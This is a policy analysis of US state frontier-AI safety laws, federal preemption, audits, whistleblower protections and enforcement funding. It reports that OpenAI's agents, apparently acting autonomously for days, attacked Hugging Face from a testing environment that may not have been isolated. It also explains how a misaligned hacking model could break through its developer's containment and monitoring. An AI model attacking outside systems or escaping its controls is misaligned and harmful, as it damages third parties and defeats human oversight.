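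The phrase "specifically regulating" worried them because, Bullock explains, courts would probably look at what a state law does as well as what it names. The Supreme Court took this approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), when it refused to let California regulate slaughterhouses indirectly by banning the sale of certain meat. By the same reasoning, a state rule on deployed chatbots could be preempted if a company could comply only by changing how it trained its model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He would have accepted preemption of only the frontier safety laws in exchange for equivalent federal rules.

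The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, came much closer to that exchange. Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the preemption clause was aimed at. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for companies that use AI, and protections for minors. It would bar "new substantive obligations", which might leave older duties alone, although the stated aim suggests otherwise. At the December panel, Fiefia criticized the bill's three-year preemption, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit comes from the June draft. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* notes that the July version has no end date, so his argument applies to it with more force.

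Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to the same roundup. Without Republican votes, the Democrats do not have enough seats to end a filibuster, which takes 60 senators, or to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber.

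### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling prevents them from adding anything. Industry groups want a ceiling, or at least one harmonised standard, because under a floor they would still face extra rules in the strictest states. State officials mostly want a floor. In November 2025, attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia urged Congress not to block state AI laws, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025).

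A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general wrote again in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. This time they asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately, with measures including federal oversight of safety testing and government-led incident responses with published findings (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026). Keith Ellison of Minnesota, who signed the letter, said that federal legislation must not preempt state regulation and must let attorneys general enforce the federal rules (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would meet only the request for enforcement powers.

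Some attorneys general insist that federal law set only a minimum that states can exceed, but Weiser's letter to Congress about an AI moratorium accepts that federal law could appropriately preempt state rules if it were robust and protective and let state attorneys general enforce it. The disagreement is then about how good a federal law has to be before states should give way to it.

ARI argues that a federal copy of SB 53 would be far from adequate. Besides objecting to weak promises, ARI says that Congress can take years to amend a law even when its members broadly agree, while California can revisit one the following year. The same text could therefore be a sensible first step for California but a poor national ceiling. ARI wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, and to give officials emergency powers.

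The FRONTIER Act would fill most of these gaps. It would create an under secretary of commerce who could set minimum requirements for frameworks. It would also require annual audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage, not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

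A federal floor would lead to disputes over which law is more protective. SB 53 is weaker than the July bill on audits but stronger on whistleblowers. ARI says the July bill gives them no way to report a violation. If courts compared whole laws, they might find California's less protective. If they compared individual provisions, developers would have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules, which is roughly what CCIA wants to avoid.

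### What each theory of change stands to lose

Supporters who value the state laws for their direct effects have no reason to care which government makes the rules. They would probably gain from replacing those laws with a federal system once it was working, because federal audits would make broken promises easier to detect. The transition is more worrying because, as ARI points out, preemption under the July bill would begin immediately, while the market for federal safety assessments would take years to develop. If the bill voided Illinois's audits before they began in 2028, there might be no working replacement.

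A federal law that keeps the common template would be less of a problem for the norms view than for the others, because it would complete what OpenAI calls reverse federalism. Preemption without a replacement, as in the 2025 moratorium, would be a bigger problem. Companies might keep publishing frameworks out of habit, but their retreat from promises to pause suggests that some habits would not last long without a legal duty.

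A ceiling would do the most damage to the groundwork view, because it would stop states from adding to their existing laws. Bullock writes that the three acts were always meant as a foundation, and that the June draft would have blocked more ambitious state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The July bill, however, would let the Secretary of Commerce delay a dangerous model, a power that the groundwork view needs and the three acts lack. The secretary's final orders would last 90 days and could be renewed on a fresh finding of risk. A supporter of the groundwork view could reasonably give up all three state laws for this power if it were likely to be used. Bullock doubts that it would be used in the near future, because the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

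## Can anyone check whether a developer keeps its commitments?

California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but only if someone outside the company finds out. State officials can learn about a breach from the developer's own documents, employees, watchdog groups, letters and subpoenas, and from audits once Illinois's rules start in 2028. The California and Illinois acts give officials no right to inspect a developer's offices or test its models, so they depend heavily on what other people tell them.

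Most of the information about whether a developer keeps its commitments comes from the developer itself. In its transparency report, it must summarise the steps it took to follow its framework for a new model, but it need not list the steps it skipped. A company that has broken a promise can admit it, lie about it, which is illegal, or leave it out, which is legally safer unless the omission makes the rest of the report misleading. Even so, a developer's own report supplied most of the evidence in the first public dispute over whether a company had broken its framework.

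### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. GPT-5.3-Codex is a model for writing software, and OpenAI treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the lower of the two danger levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. It was the first model OpenAI had launched with that rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was this capable, but the model had passed all three of the company's cybersecurity benchmarks, and OpenAI could not rule out that it had this level of capability.

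The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's denial on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

The disputed clause is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. For each danger level, the table lists what a model can do, the harm that could follow, and safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model that is good at hacking might break through the systems its developer uses to contain and monitor it.

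OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model with high cyber capability also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It conceded in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every High model needed the safeguards, which it said it had not intended.

Those words appear in the table's column on harm, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could get past its technical controls. The safeguards column has no such condition, so the Midas Project's reading seems to fit the text better. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it could make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that a model's lack of autonomy belongs in the safeguards report as an argument for reviewers to weigh,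 and is not a reason to skip the report. Still, a company might reasonably apply a safeguard only where the danger it guards against can arise, and a court could accept either reading.

On OpenAI's reading, the model's autonomy is decisive, but the evidence about it was thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

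The system card contains a reason for doubt. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and found that it kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. This doesn't prove that the model could run a whole attack unaided. But OpenAI had applied its other cybersecurity safeguards because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, and it was not as cautious about autonomy.

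If the clause did apply, OpenAI probably had not met it. The company was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the clause means and whether the model was autonomous, much less about what OpenAI did.

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on, or even confirm or deny, any investigation. No outcome appears to be public. Prosecutors normally stay silent about investigations, but the silence means other developers have learned nothing from the case about how California interprets a framework.

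### How ambiguous wording protects a developer

The attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the Midas Project's reading is correct before OpenAI's conduct counted as a breach. A safety framework under SB 53 is a bit like a contract, because a private company writes it, and a bit like a penal law, because the state punishes violations. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt a developer, but they tend to interpret an unclear penal law in favour of the defendant, which would help it. Until a court decides how to interpret an unclear framework, a prosecutor with limited time has a reason to prefer an easier case.

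Ambiguity also helps a company comply with SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a promise has two reasonable readings, a company that sincerely adopts the more convenient one can say it kept the promise. The exemption does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework, so a company acting in good faith could still be liable for a breach.

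A developer can then settle the ambiguity in its own favour. OpenAI explained what it had meant in a system card published with the model, and said it would make this explicit in later versions of the framework. The company would have to justify a material change in public, but it is debatable whether a "clarification" that removes an apparent duty counts as one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, accused OpenAI of calling the rule ambiguous instead of admitting a breach or updating the framework before the release.

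Even the legal status of the Preparedness Framework is unclear. Nolan treated it as binding under SB 53 in a February article, but in July she called it a voluntary commitment (Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). By then OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it now presents as its framework under California law. That document did not exist in February, so either the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework at the time, or OpenAI needed some other published document to meet a duty that had begun on 1 January.

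The same safeguard came up again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI's February defence could not cover a model that had reportedly worked on its own for days, because such a model clearly had long-range autonomy. He and other critics also thought the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But Johnston conceded that the wording was open to dispute. One test for Critical is whether a model can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face would qualify.

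The February case is still partly encouraging, because a small group with no inside access identified a possible breach within days. It could do so because OpenAI had published both its promise and a fairly candid account of its safeguards. Lawyers at other developers might therefore advise making future system cards less candid.

### What employees can report, and to whom

An employee can reveal what a system card leaves out, such as an instruction to skip a test or a warning that managers ignored. But SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers only safety staff, so it does not protect an accountant who sees an alarming email.

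A covered employee can be mistaken and still be protected from retaliation. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* gives the standard as "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, a safety engineer who reasonably thought that OpenAI had skipped a required safeguard could report it and still be protected, even if a judge later agreed with OpenAI.

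Reporting a danger that breaks no law is harder, because the danger must be specific, substantial and large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. A general worry that the company is moving too fast would not qualify. Neither would evidence that a model might help someone kill 20 people, because that is below the act's threshold.

Commentators disagree about which whistleblowers are protected, partly because general employment laws overlap with the AI acts. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, write that all employees can now report a violation of SB 53. The act's own section is narrower, but they are right in practice because California's general whistleblower law also applies. New York relies on its general labour law, which protects reports of dangers as well as violations and covers former employees and some contractors.

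| Law | Who is protected | What they must believe | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | With reasonable cause, that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, or a responsible person in the company |
| California, general law | Any employee | With reasonable cause, that someone has broken the law | Government agencies, or a responsible person in the company |
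| Illinois, SB 315 | Same group as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus the state's emergency management agency |
| Illinois, general law as amended | Any employee | In good faith, that the company has breached the AI act | Government agencies or a supervisor |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Reasonably, that there is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies or a supervisor |

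None of these routes includes journalists. SB 53's list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports, so a covered employee who wants the act's protection should go to the attorney general instead. The Illinois General Assembly seems to have made a drafting error, because it exempted employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Other exemptions might still keep a report secret, though a nervous employee could reasonably want a clearer guarantee.

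Outside evaluators are in a worse position. Developers hire them to look for dangerous abilities, so they may know more about a model than most of the company's staff. According to Ganz and Koch, legislators cut from SB 53, at the last minute, a provision that would have protected these evaluators. A developer can use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator from reporting a serious problem to a regulator or even to the developer's own board. Ganz and Koch hope that the Office of Emergency Services will compensate by demanding more detailed risk assessments. This seems optimistic, because the office has no general power to write rules.

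Legal protection also achieves little if employees think nobody will understand their concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, surveyed employees of frontier developers. Every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch report this result without a sample size, and Koch founded the initiative.

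How much the survey shows depends on how many employees answered it. If five randomly chosen employees all said they lacked confidence in the government, as many as 45 percent of all employees could still have confidence in it, at the usual 95 percent level. With 100 respondents, that figure would fall to about 3 percent. The respondents were probably not a random sample, since people who answer a whistleblowing group's questions may well distrust officials more than their colleagues do. The survey is a reason to worry, but it doesn't measure opinion across the industry. Whatever the true figure, the remedy is to have officials who can assess a technical report, and California has only begun to hire them.

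### Letters and subpoenas

An attorney general can also simply ask a developer for information. In August 2026, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In a letter sent on the coalition's behalf, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was in fact isolated. The letter's footnotes cite Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware, so the states evidently relied at least partly on the press. Neither Iowa nor Pennsylvania has a frontier AI safety law.

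A company can ignore a letter or answer it vaguely, but a subpoena legally compels it to produce documents. A subpoena is probably the state's most far-reaching tool, and California's attorney general can issue one under general investigative powers that predate SB 53. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, one could obtain the Safety Advisory Group's assessment, records of any internal disagreement over the disputed clause, and earlier drafts showing what OpenAI meant by the clause. SB 53 helps by making companies keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years.

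But investigators must know roughly what to ask for, and they usually send a subpoena only after something makes them suspicious. California subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had become public knowledge. Officials would have little reason to investigate a skipped test that led to no visible harm. A subpoena also cannot obtain records that the company never made, such as the results of an autonomy test that nobody had developed.

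### What Illinois's auditors will check

Audits would happen every year, whether or not anything seems wrong. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move away from relying only on what developers report about themselves.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety.

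Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make them read sensitive material on its premises, and may forbid them to copy it or take notes. They must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency, and describe any material deviation and the reason for it. They must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Incident reporting and whistleblower rules are in other sections of the act, so the audit covers them only where the framework does.

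Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. National Law Review wrongly says that the state receives the full report. The developer keeps the unredacted version for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The act exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps by subpoena.

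An auditor with this access would have learned much more about GPT-5.3-Codex than the Midas Project could. The auditor could have asked engineers how they used the model, looked at the autonomy tests and read the Safety Advisory Group's reasons. It would still have had to decide what the disputed clause meant, and a law firm or accountancy under contract to OpenAI might have been reluctant to tell the company that it had misread its own policy.

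An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have partly addressed this problem by requiring auditors to check whether a developer's policy was clear enough for anyone to tell if the developer was following it. Legislators removed the audits before the bill passed. OpenAI, which has admitted that its wording was ambiguous, would have had difficulty with that check. Illinois doesn't explicitly require auditors to make it, though a good auditor might recommend clearer wording.

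Even a perfect audit of this kind would not show that a model is safe. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape the Illinois bill, told WTOP that a company could keep all its promises and have an auditor confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". For example, a developer might promise to spend 100 hours looking for ways round a model's safeguards. An auditor could confirm the hours from records. To decide whether 100 hours was enough, or whether the remaining weaknesses are tolerable, the auditor would have to judge the model itself, which the Illinois act does not require. As the next step, Wisor wants outside evaluators to make such judgements before release.

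The trade association TechNet objected even to the narrower task of checking compliance. Its representative Ninia Linero told legislators in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. She has a point about standards, which accountants have spent decades developing for financial statements. But her objection applies much more to judging safety than to checking compliance, because whether a developer ran a test it had promised is mostly a matter of fact.

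### Whether a paid auditor will report bad news

The more serious problem may be that the auditor wants the developer to hire it again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) shows what this incentive can do in another field. It describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent teams measured again and found that about 59 percent did.

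For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

Illinois has adopted almost none of these changes. It bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which removes the crudest form of pressure, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year. Gujarat differed in many ways, and a well-known American audit firm has more reputation to lose than a small local laboratory. But an auditor's generous interpretation of a safety framework is harder to expose than a false pollution reading, which can be checked fairly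 easily by measuring again.

Reputation has not been enough to keep auditors reliable in finance. In 2000, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. In response, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the lead partners on an audit to rotate, and created a public board to inspect them. Illinois's rule on financial interests might not stop a firm from selling a developer both consulting and an audit, and the act doesn't require lead partners to rotate or auditors to be inspected.

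Inspection is necessary even where standards are mature. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created, found in 2023 that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in about 46 percent of the audits it examined. The board concentrates on riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. Nobody in Illinois has the job of producing a comparable figure for AI audits.

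The audit market is also likely to be tiny. National Law Review expects the act to cover only a handful of companies for now, so there may be fewer than ten audits a year. Few organisations know enough about frontier models to do the work, and many people with that knowledge have worked for a developer or hope to. A specialist auditor with three clients could lose a third of its audit income if one left. Large accounting firms depend less on any single client, and they could hire or subcontract technical experts, which the act seems to allow. Legislators had delayed SB 53's audits until 2030 to give the industry time to grow, but critics thought existing firms could manage much sooner.

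Under the same draft of SB 53, an auditor could have owed up to $10,000 if it was negligent, or if it knowingly misstated or left out a material fact in its report to the attorney general. That is very little, only 2 percent of the fee on a hypothetical $500,000 contract, and the auditor would owe it only if somebody discovered the failure. Illinois's fines apply only to developers, although an auditor that commits fraud could still be liable under other laws.

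### What California added in September 2026

Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The bill's 2025 version would have required auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Such a registry would help developers find auditors and help officials notice repeated complaints about the same auditor. But enrolment alone is little evidence of competence, and a registry does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

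SB 813 is more ambitious because it creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risk. As first drafted in 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteered. Certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Supporters saw this defence as a reward that would persuade companies to accept outside scrutiny. But the design carried the same danger as in Gujarat, and the size of the reward made it worse, because developers would have had a strong reason to look for whichever body certified most easily.

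Outside assessors could fill the gap that Wisor described if they judge how much risk a model poses, and not only whether its developer followed a plan. TechNet's objection would then apply in full, because someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable and which tests can measure it. OpenAI's experience with long-range autonomy suggests that some of those tests do not exist yet.

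## Do the enforcing offices have the staff, money and penalties they need?

Even if an employee or auditor exposes a developer's broken promise, the developer owes no civil penalty until an attorney general takes it to court. Effective enforcement requires lawyers, staff who can understand a technical safety report, and penalties large enough to matter to the company. California's budget papers show fairly precisely how many staff the state has funded. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 2027, so for now the powers in the statutes are the best guide to what their offices can do.

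### California's attorney general

California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, received eight posts and $2.2 million for SB 53 in fiscal year 2026–27, falling to $2.1 million a year afterwards, according to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026). An April agenda from the Assembly Budget Committee (2026) lists the new staff's duties as reviewing whistleblower complaints, writing a yearly report on them and enforcing the act. It doesn't specify how many of the eight will be lawyers or how many will have technical training.

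The request includes $250,000 for outside consultants with deep technical expertise. The department expected computing experts to charge $500 to $1,000 an hour for work on a law about social media warning labels. At those rates, $250,000 would pay for 250 to 500 hours, or about six to twelve weeks of one expert's time. That might be enough to investigate one disputed safeguard, but probably not to check a developer's compliance with its whole framework.

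Another of the department's requests suggests roughly how many cases the SB 53 team could handle. The department asked for three posts and $1.1 million a year to pursue illegal online gambling, and expected to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The SB 53 team has twice the money, so on the same assumptions it could run two to four cases at once if it did nothing else. That is a reasonable number for a law that covers only a handful of large developers.

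But the funding began only on 1 July, the start of California's fiscal year and six months after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project made its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex before the new posts existed, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two weeks after the funding began. The department has about 6,000 posts and could have reassigned lawyers, but it also needed them for other work. The Assembly Budget Committee noted that the department had filed more than 50 lawsuits against the federal government in the past year.

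In late 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). By February 2026 his office was building in-house expertise through a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, which cited an interview he gave to Reuters.

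Much of what Mediafax reported from the interview was about other harms from AI. Bonta talked about chatbots that hold sexual conversations with minors or tell them how to kill themselves, and about his investigation of sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot Grok. He also said California was still watching how OpenAI keeps its products safe. A technologist who spends the year on chatbots and fake images will have little time to work out whether a coding model can get past its developer's controls.

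When the department asked for money to enforce AB 853, a related law on labelling AI-generated content, it said it lacked the legal and technical resources to detect violations on the scale required. An agency asking for money has an incentive to stress its needs, but the statement is plausible.

SB 69, a 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, sought to require the department to build this expertise. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025), the department would have to designate a team for AI, recruit or train staff, and report to the legislature every year from 2027. This requirement would be useful because a later attorney general can drop a programme that no statute requires.

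### California's reporting channel

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) received two posts and $618,000 a year for SB 53. These are roughly one in a thousand of its 1,900 or so posts. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) listed the request next to one for three posts and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for household pets during evacuations. A subcommittee approved the pet request by three votes to none and the SB 53 request by two to one, according to the outcomes in its *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* for 28 May.

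Legislators had only a rough idea of the cost when they gave Cal OES the job. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relayed an estimate that Cal OES might need "low millions of dollars annually", several times what it received. Senate budget staff later reported that, according to the administration, late amendments had kept the office's costs out of the fiscal analysis. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the committee's estimate, unless the administration meant a different analysis.

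By May 2026, before its new funding began, Cal OES had opened a secure online portal, described on the page for its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers can use the portal to report critical safety incidents and file their summaries of risk from internal use. Members of the public can also use it to report incidents.

In May the page was mostly text from the act, with no guidance on how detailed a summary should be and no count of the reports received. Cal OES must send its first yearly report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but the report can't legally include anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. So it could leave out the technical details that would help other developers avoid similar failures.

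Two people can probably keep up with the paperwork. If five large developers each send a summary every three months, Cal OES will receive 20 a year, plus any incident reports. But Cal OES has no general power to write rules, so it cannot require a common format. If a summary is vague, staff can ask for more detail but cannot require it.

They may get help from colleagues at the cybersecurity centre, which received two more posts in the same budget to write a guide for sharing information about AI threats. But Cal OES has struggled with an earlier technical project. In 2018 it expected to finish a new emergency telephone system by 2022, at a cost of about $132 million over five years. It has since spent $457 million and now expects to finish in 2030. Senate staff wrote that its earlier updates had omitted or understated significant problems. A web portal is much easier to build than a telephone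 network, but the legislature will also depend on Cal OES to report honestly on AI incidents.

California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whom the act should cover. It received money for one manager and $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants, but the $360,000 is for one year only.

### The offices in New York and Illinois

New York's new AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and charges them for the cost of that supervision. Since 2017 the department has required financial firms to report certain cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same limit that the RAISE Act sets for AI developers. Its staff therefore know how to handle confidential reports from powerful companies, but the new office will need people who understand frontier models.

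New York's office can adopt regulations, which should make a small staff more effective. It could issue one rule on what every developer's summary must include, while California's officials may have to argue about this with each developer.

Illinois, like California, gave the job to a disaster agency. From 2028, developers must pay for their own yearly audits, so Illinois can have each company checked without employing the auditors. The state will still need someone who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

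The fees that New York and Illinois charge developers seem to cover only the administering offices' costs. The attorneys general, who sue for civil penalties, would then need other funding for those lawsuits. An office could collect strong evidence of a violation, and the attorney general might still not sue because the lawyers were busy with other cases.

| Office | Main task | Money | Power over the duties |
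|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Whistleblower reports, lawsuits | General budget; 8 posts, $2.2 million | None; legislators removed a power to adjust the act's scope |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, summaries on internal use | General budget; 2 posts, $618,000 | Can accept equivalent federal reporting rules |
| California Department of Technology | Advice on definitions | General budget; 1 post, plus $360,000 for one year | None |
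| New York Department of Financial Services | Register, incident reports, summaries | Fees on large developers | Can adopt regulations |
| Illinois emergency management agency | Register, incident reports, summaries, audits | Fees on large developers | Must agree to any change in the schedule for summaries |

### How California's staffing compares

California's three offices have eleven posts for SB 53 and about $3.2 million in the first year, not counting the salary of the manager at the Department of Technology. In the same budget, the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, received about $4 million and nine additional posts, six of them for enforcement. The privacy agency therefore gained nearly as many posts in one year as the three offices have in total for SB 53.

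The comparison with the privacy agency is a little unfair, because that agency polices thousands of businesses. If SB 53 covers between five and ten large developers, California has at least one staff position for each of them, a ratio few regulators have.

But the eleven staff have a harder job than the ratio suggests. A privacy investigator can often visit a website and check whether the button for refusing the sale of personal data works. An investigator checking whether a developer tested a model as promised needs internal records and enough knowledge to interpret them. Excluding consultants, the attorney general's budget is about $244,000 per post, including benefits and overheads. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers much more than that in salary and shares.

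British spending gives an idea of what independent testing costs. In 2023 the government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but has no power to punish developers. California can sue developers, but it cannot afford a laboratory. Its offices could borrow expertise from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though that might be difficult while the Trump administration is challenging state AI laws.

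California probably has enough staff to pursue a few violations that someone else has already uncovered, but it doesn't have enough to find many itself.

### Who should pay for enforcement

California pays for its SB 53 staff from the General Fund, the main state budget, so developers can't threaten to withhold the money. But the staff compete with schools and prisons for funding, and in 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature, warned that repeated deficits had left no room for new permanent commitments. Bloomberg Government's *California’s AI bills run up against cash-strapped state budget* (2025) had already reported that legislators might trim AI bills to save money.

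The General Fund also depends on the AI industry. The Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget* says that AI-related tax revenue continued to "shore up California's budget", and that General Fund tax revenue over three years was $18 billion higher than the governor had forecast in January. The caucus wanted to show that the governor's spending was unsustainable, but if it is right about the revenue, California has a financial reason not to slow the industry down. A crash in AI would also shrink the budget for oversight just when struggling companies had the most reason to cut spending on safety.

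California usually pays for regulation with fees. The Legislative Analyst's Office cites the Department of Consumer Affairs, which licenses doctors, accountants and other professionals and planned to cover its entire $757 million budget with fees. If five large AI developers shared California's $3.2 million equally, each would pay about $640,000. That is 0.003 percent of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion and 0.13 percent for one with $500 million.

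A regulator that depends on fees from five companies is less likely to go easy on them than a private auditor would be, because a developer can't replace the state with a more lenient regulator. A developer can still lobby legislators to keep the fees low, which would keep the staff small.

Fee revenue isn't always stable either. California's main fund for regulating firearms relies on a charge for each gun purchase. It took in just over $43 million in 2020–21, when sales were high, but officials now expect about $32 million a year, and costs have brought the fund close to insolvency. New York and Illinois avoid this problem by basing their AI fees on the enforcing office's costs.

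Penalties could also pay for enforcement. California's Unfair Competition Law is a general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Penalties won under it go into a fund that pays for enforcing AB 853 and that the attorney general can use for further consumer cases. But the state borrowed $280 million from this fund over two years to support the General Fund. Officials projected that the penalty fund's balance would fall from $216 million in mid-2025 to $1.9 million in mid-2027. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027–28, but they have no mandatory repayment date.

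Penalties would be an especially poor way to fund enforcement of SB 53. To cover the $2.8 million a year that the attorney general and Cal OES receive for the act, California would have to win nearly three maximum penalties every year. If every developer obeyed the law, there would be no penalty income, and the state would have to dismiss the staff who check compliance. An office funded by penalties would also have a reason to prefer easy cases to important ones.

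The privacy agency's funding is more secure. When Californians voted to create the agency in 2020, they also guaranteed it about $10 million a year from the General Fund, adjusted for the cost of living. Legislators could give the SB 53 staff a similar guarantee, though a later legislature could repeal it more easily than one passed by voters.

### When a fine is large enough to deter

A fine deters a company if its expected cost, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, is greater than what the company gains from the breach. Suppose again that outsiders discover one breach in five, and that the attorney general wins a penalty in half of those cases. The developer then has a one in ten chance of paying, so a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000 and should deter only breaches worth less than that.

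A $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of yearly revenue, or about 26 minutes' worth, for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. For a company just above the act's $500 million threshold, it is about 17.5 hours' worth. Comparing the fine with revenue is slightly misleading, because a company deciding whether to break the law should compare the fine with what it would gain.

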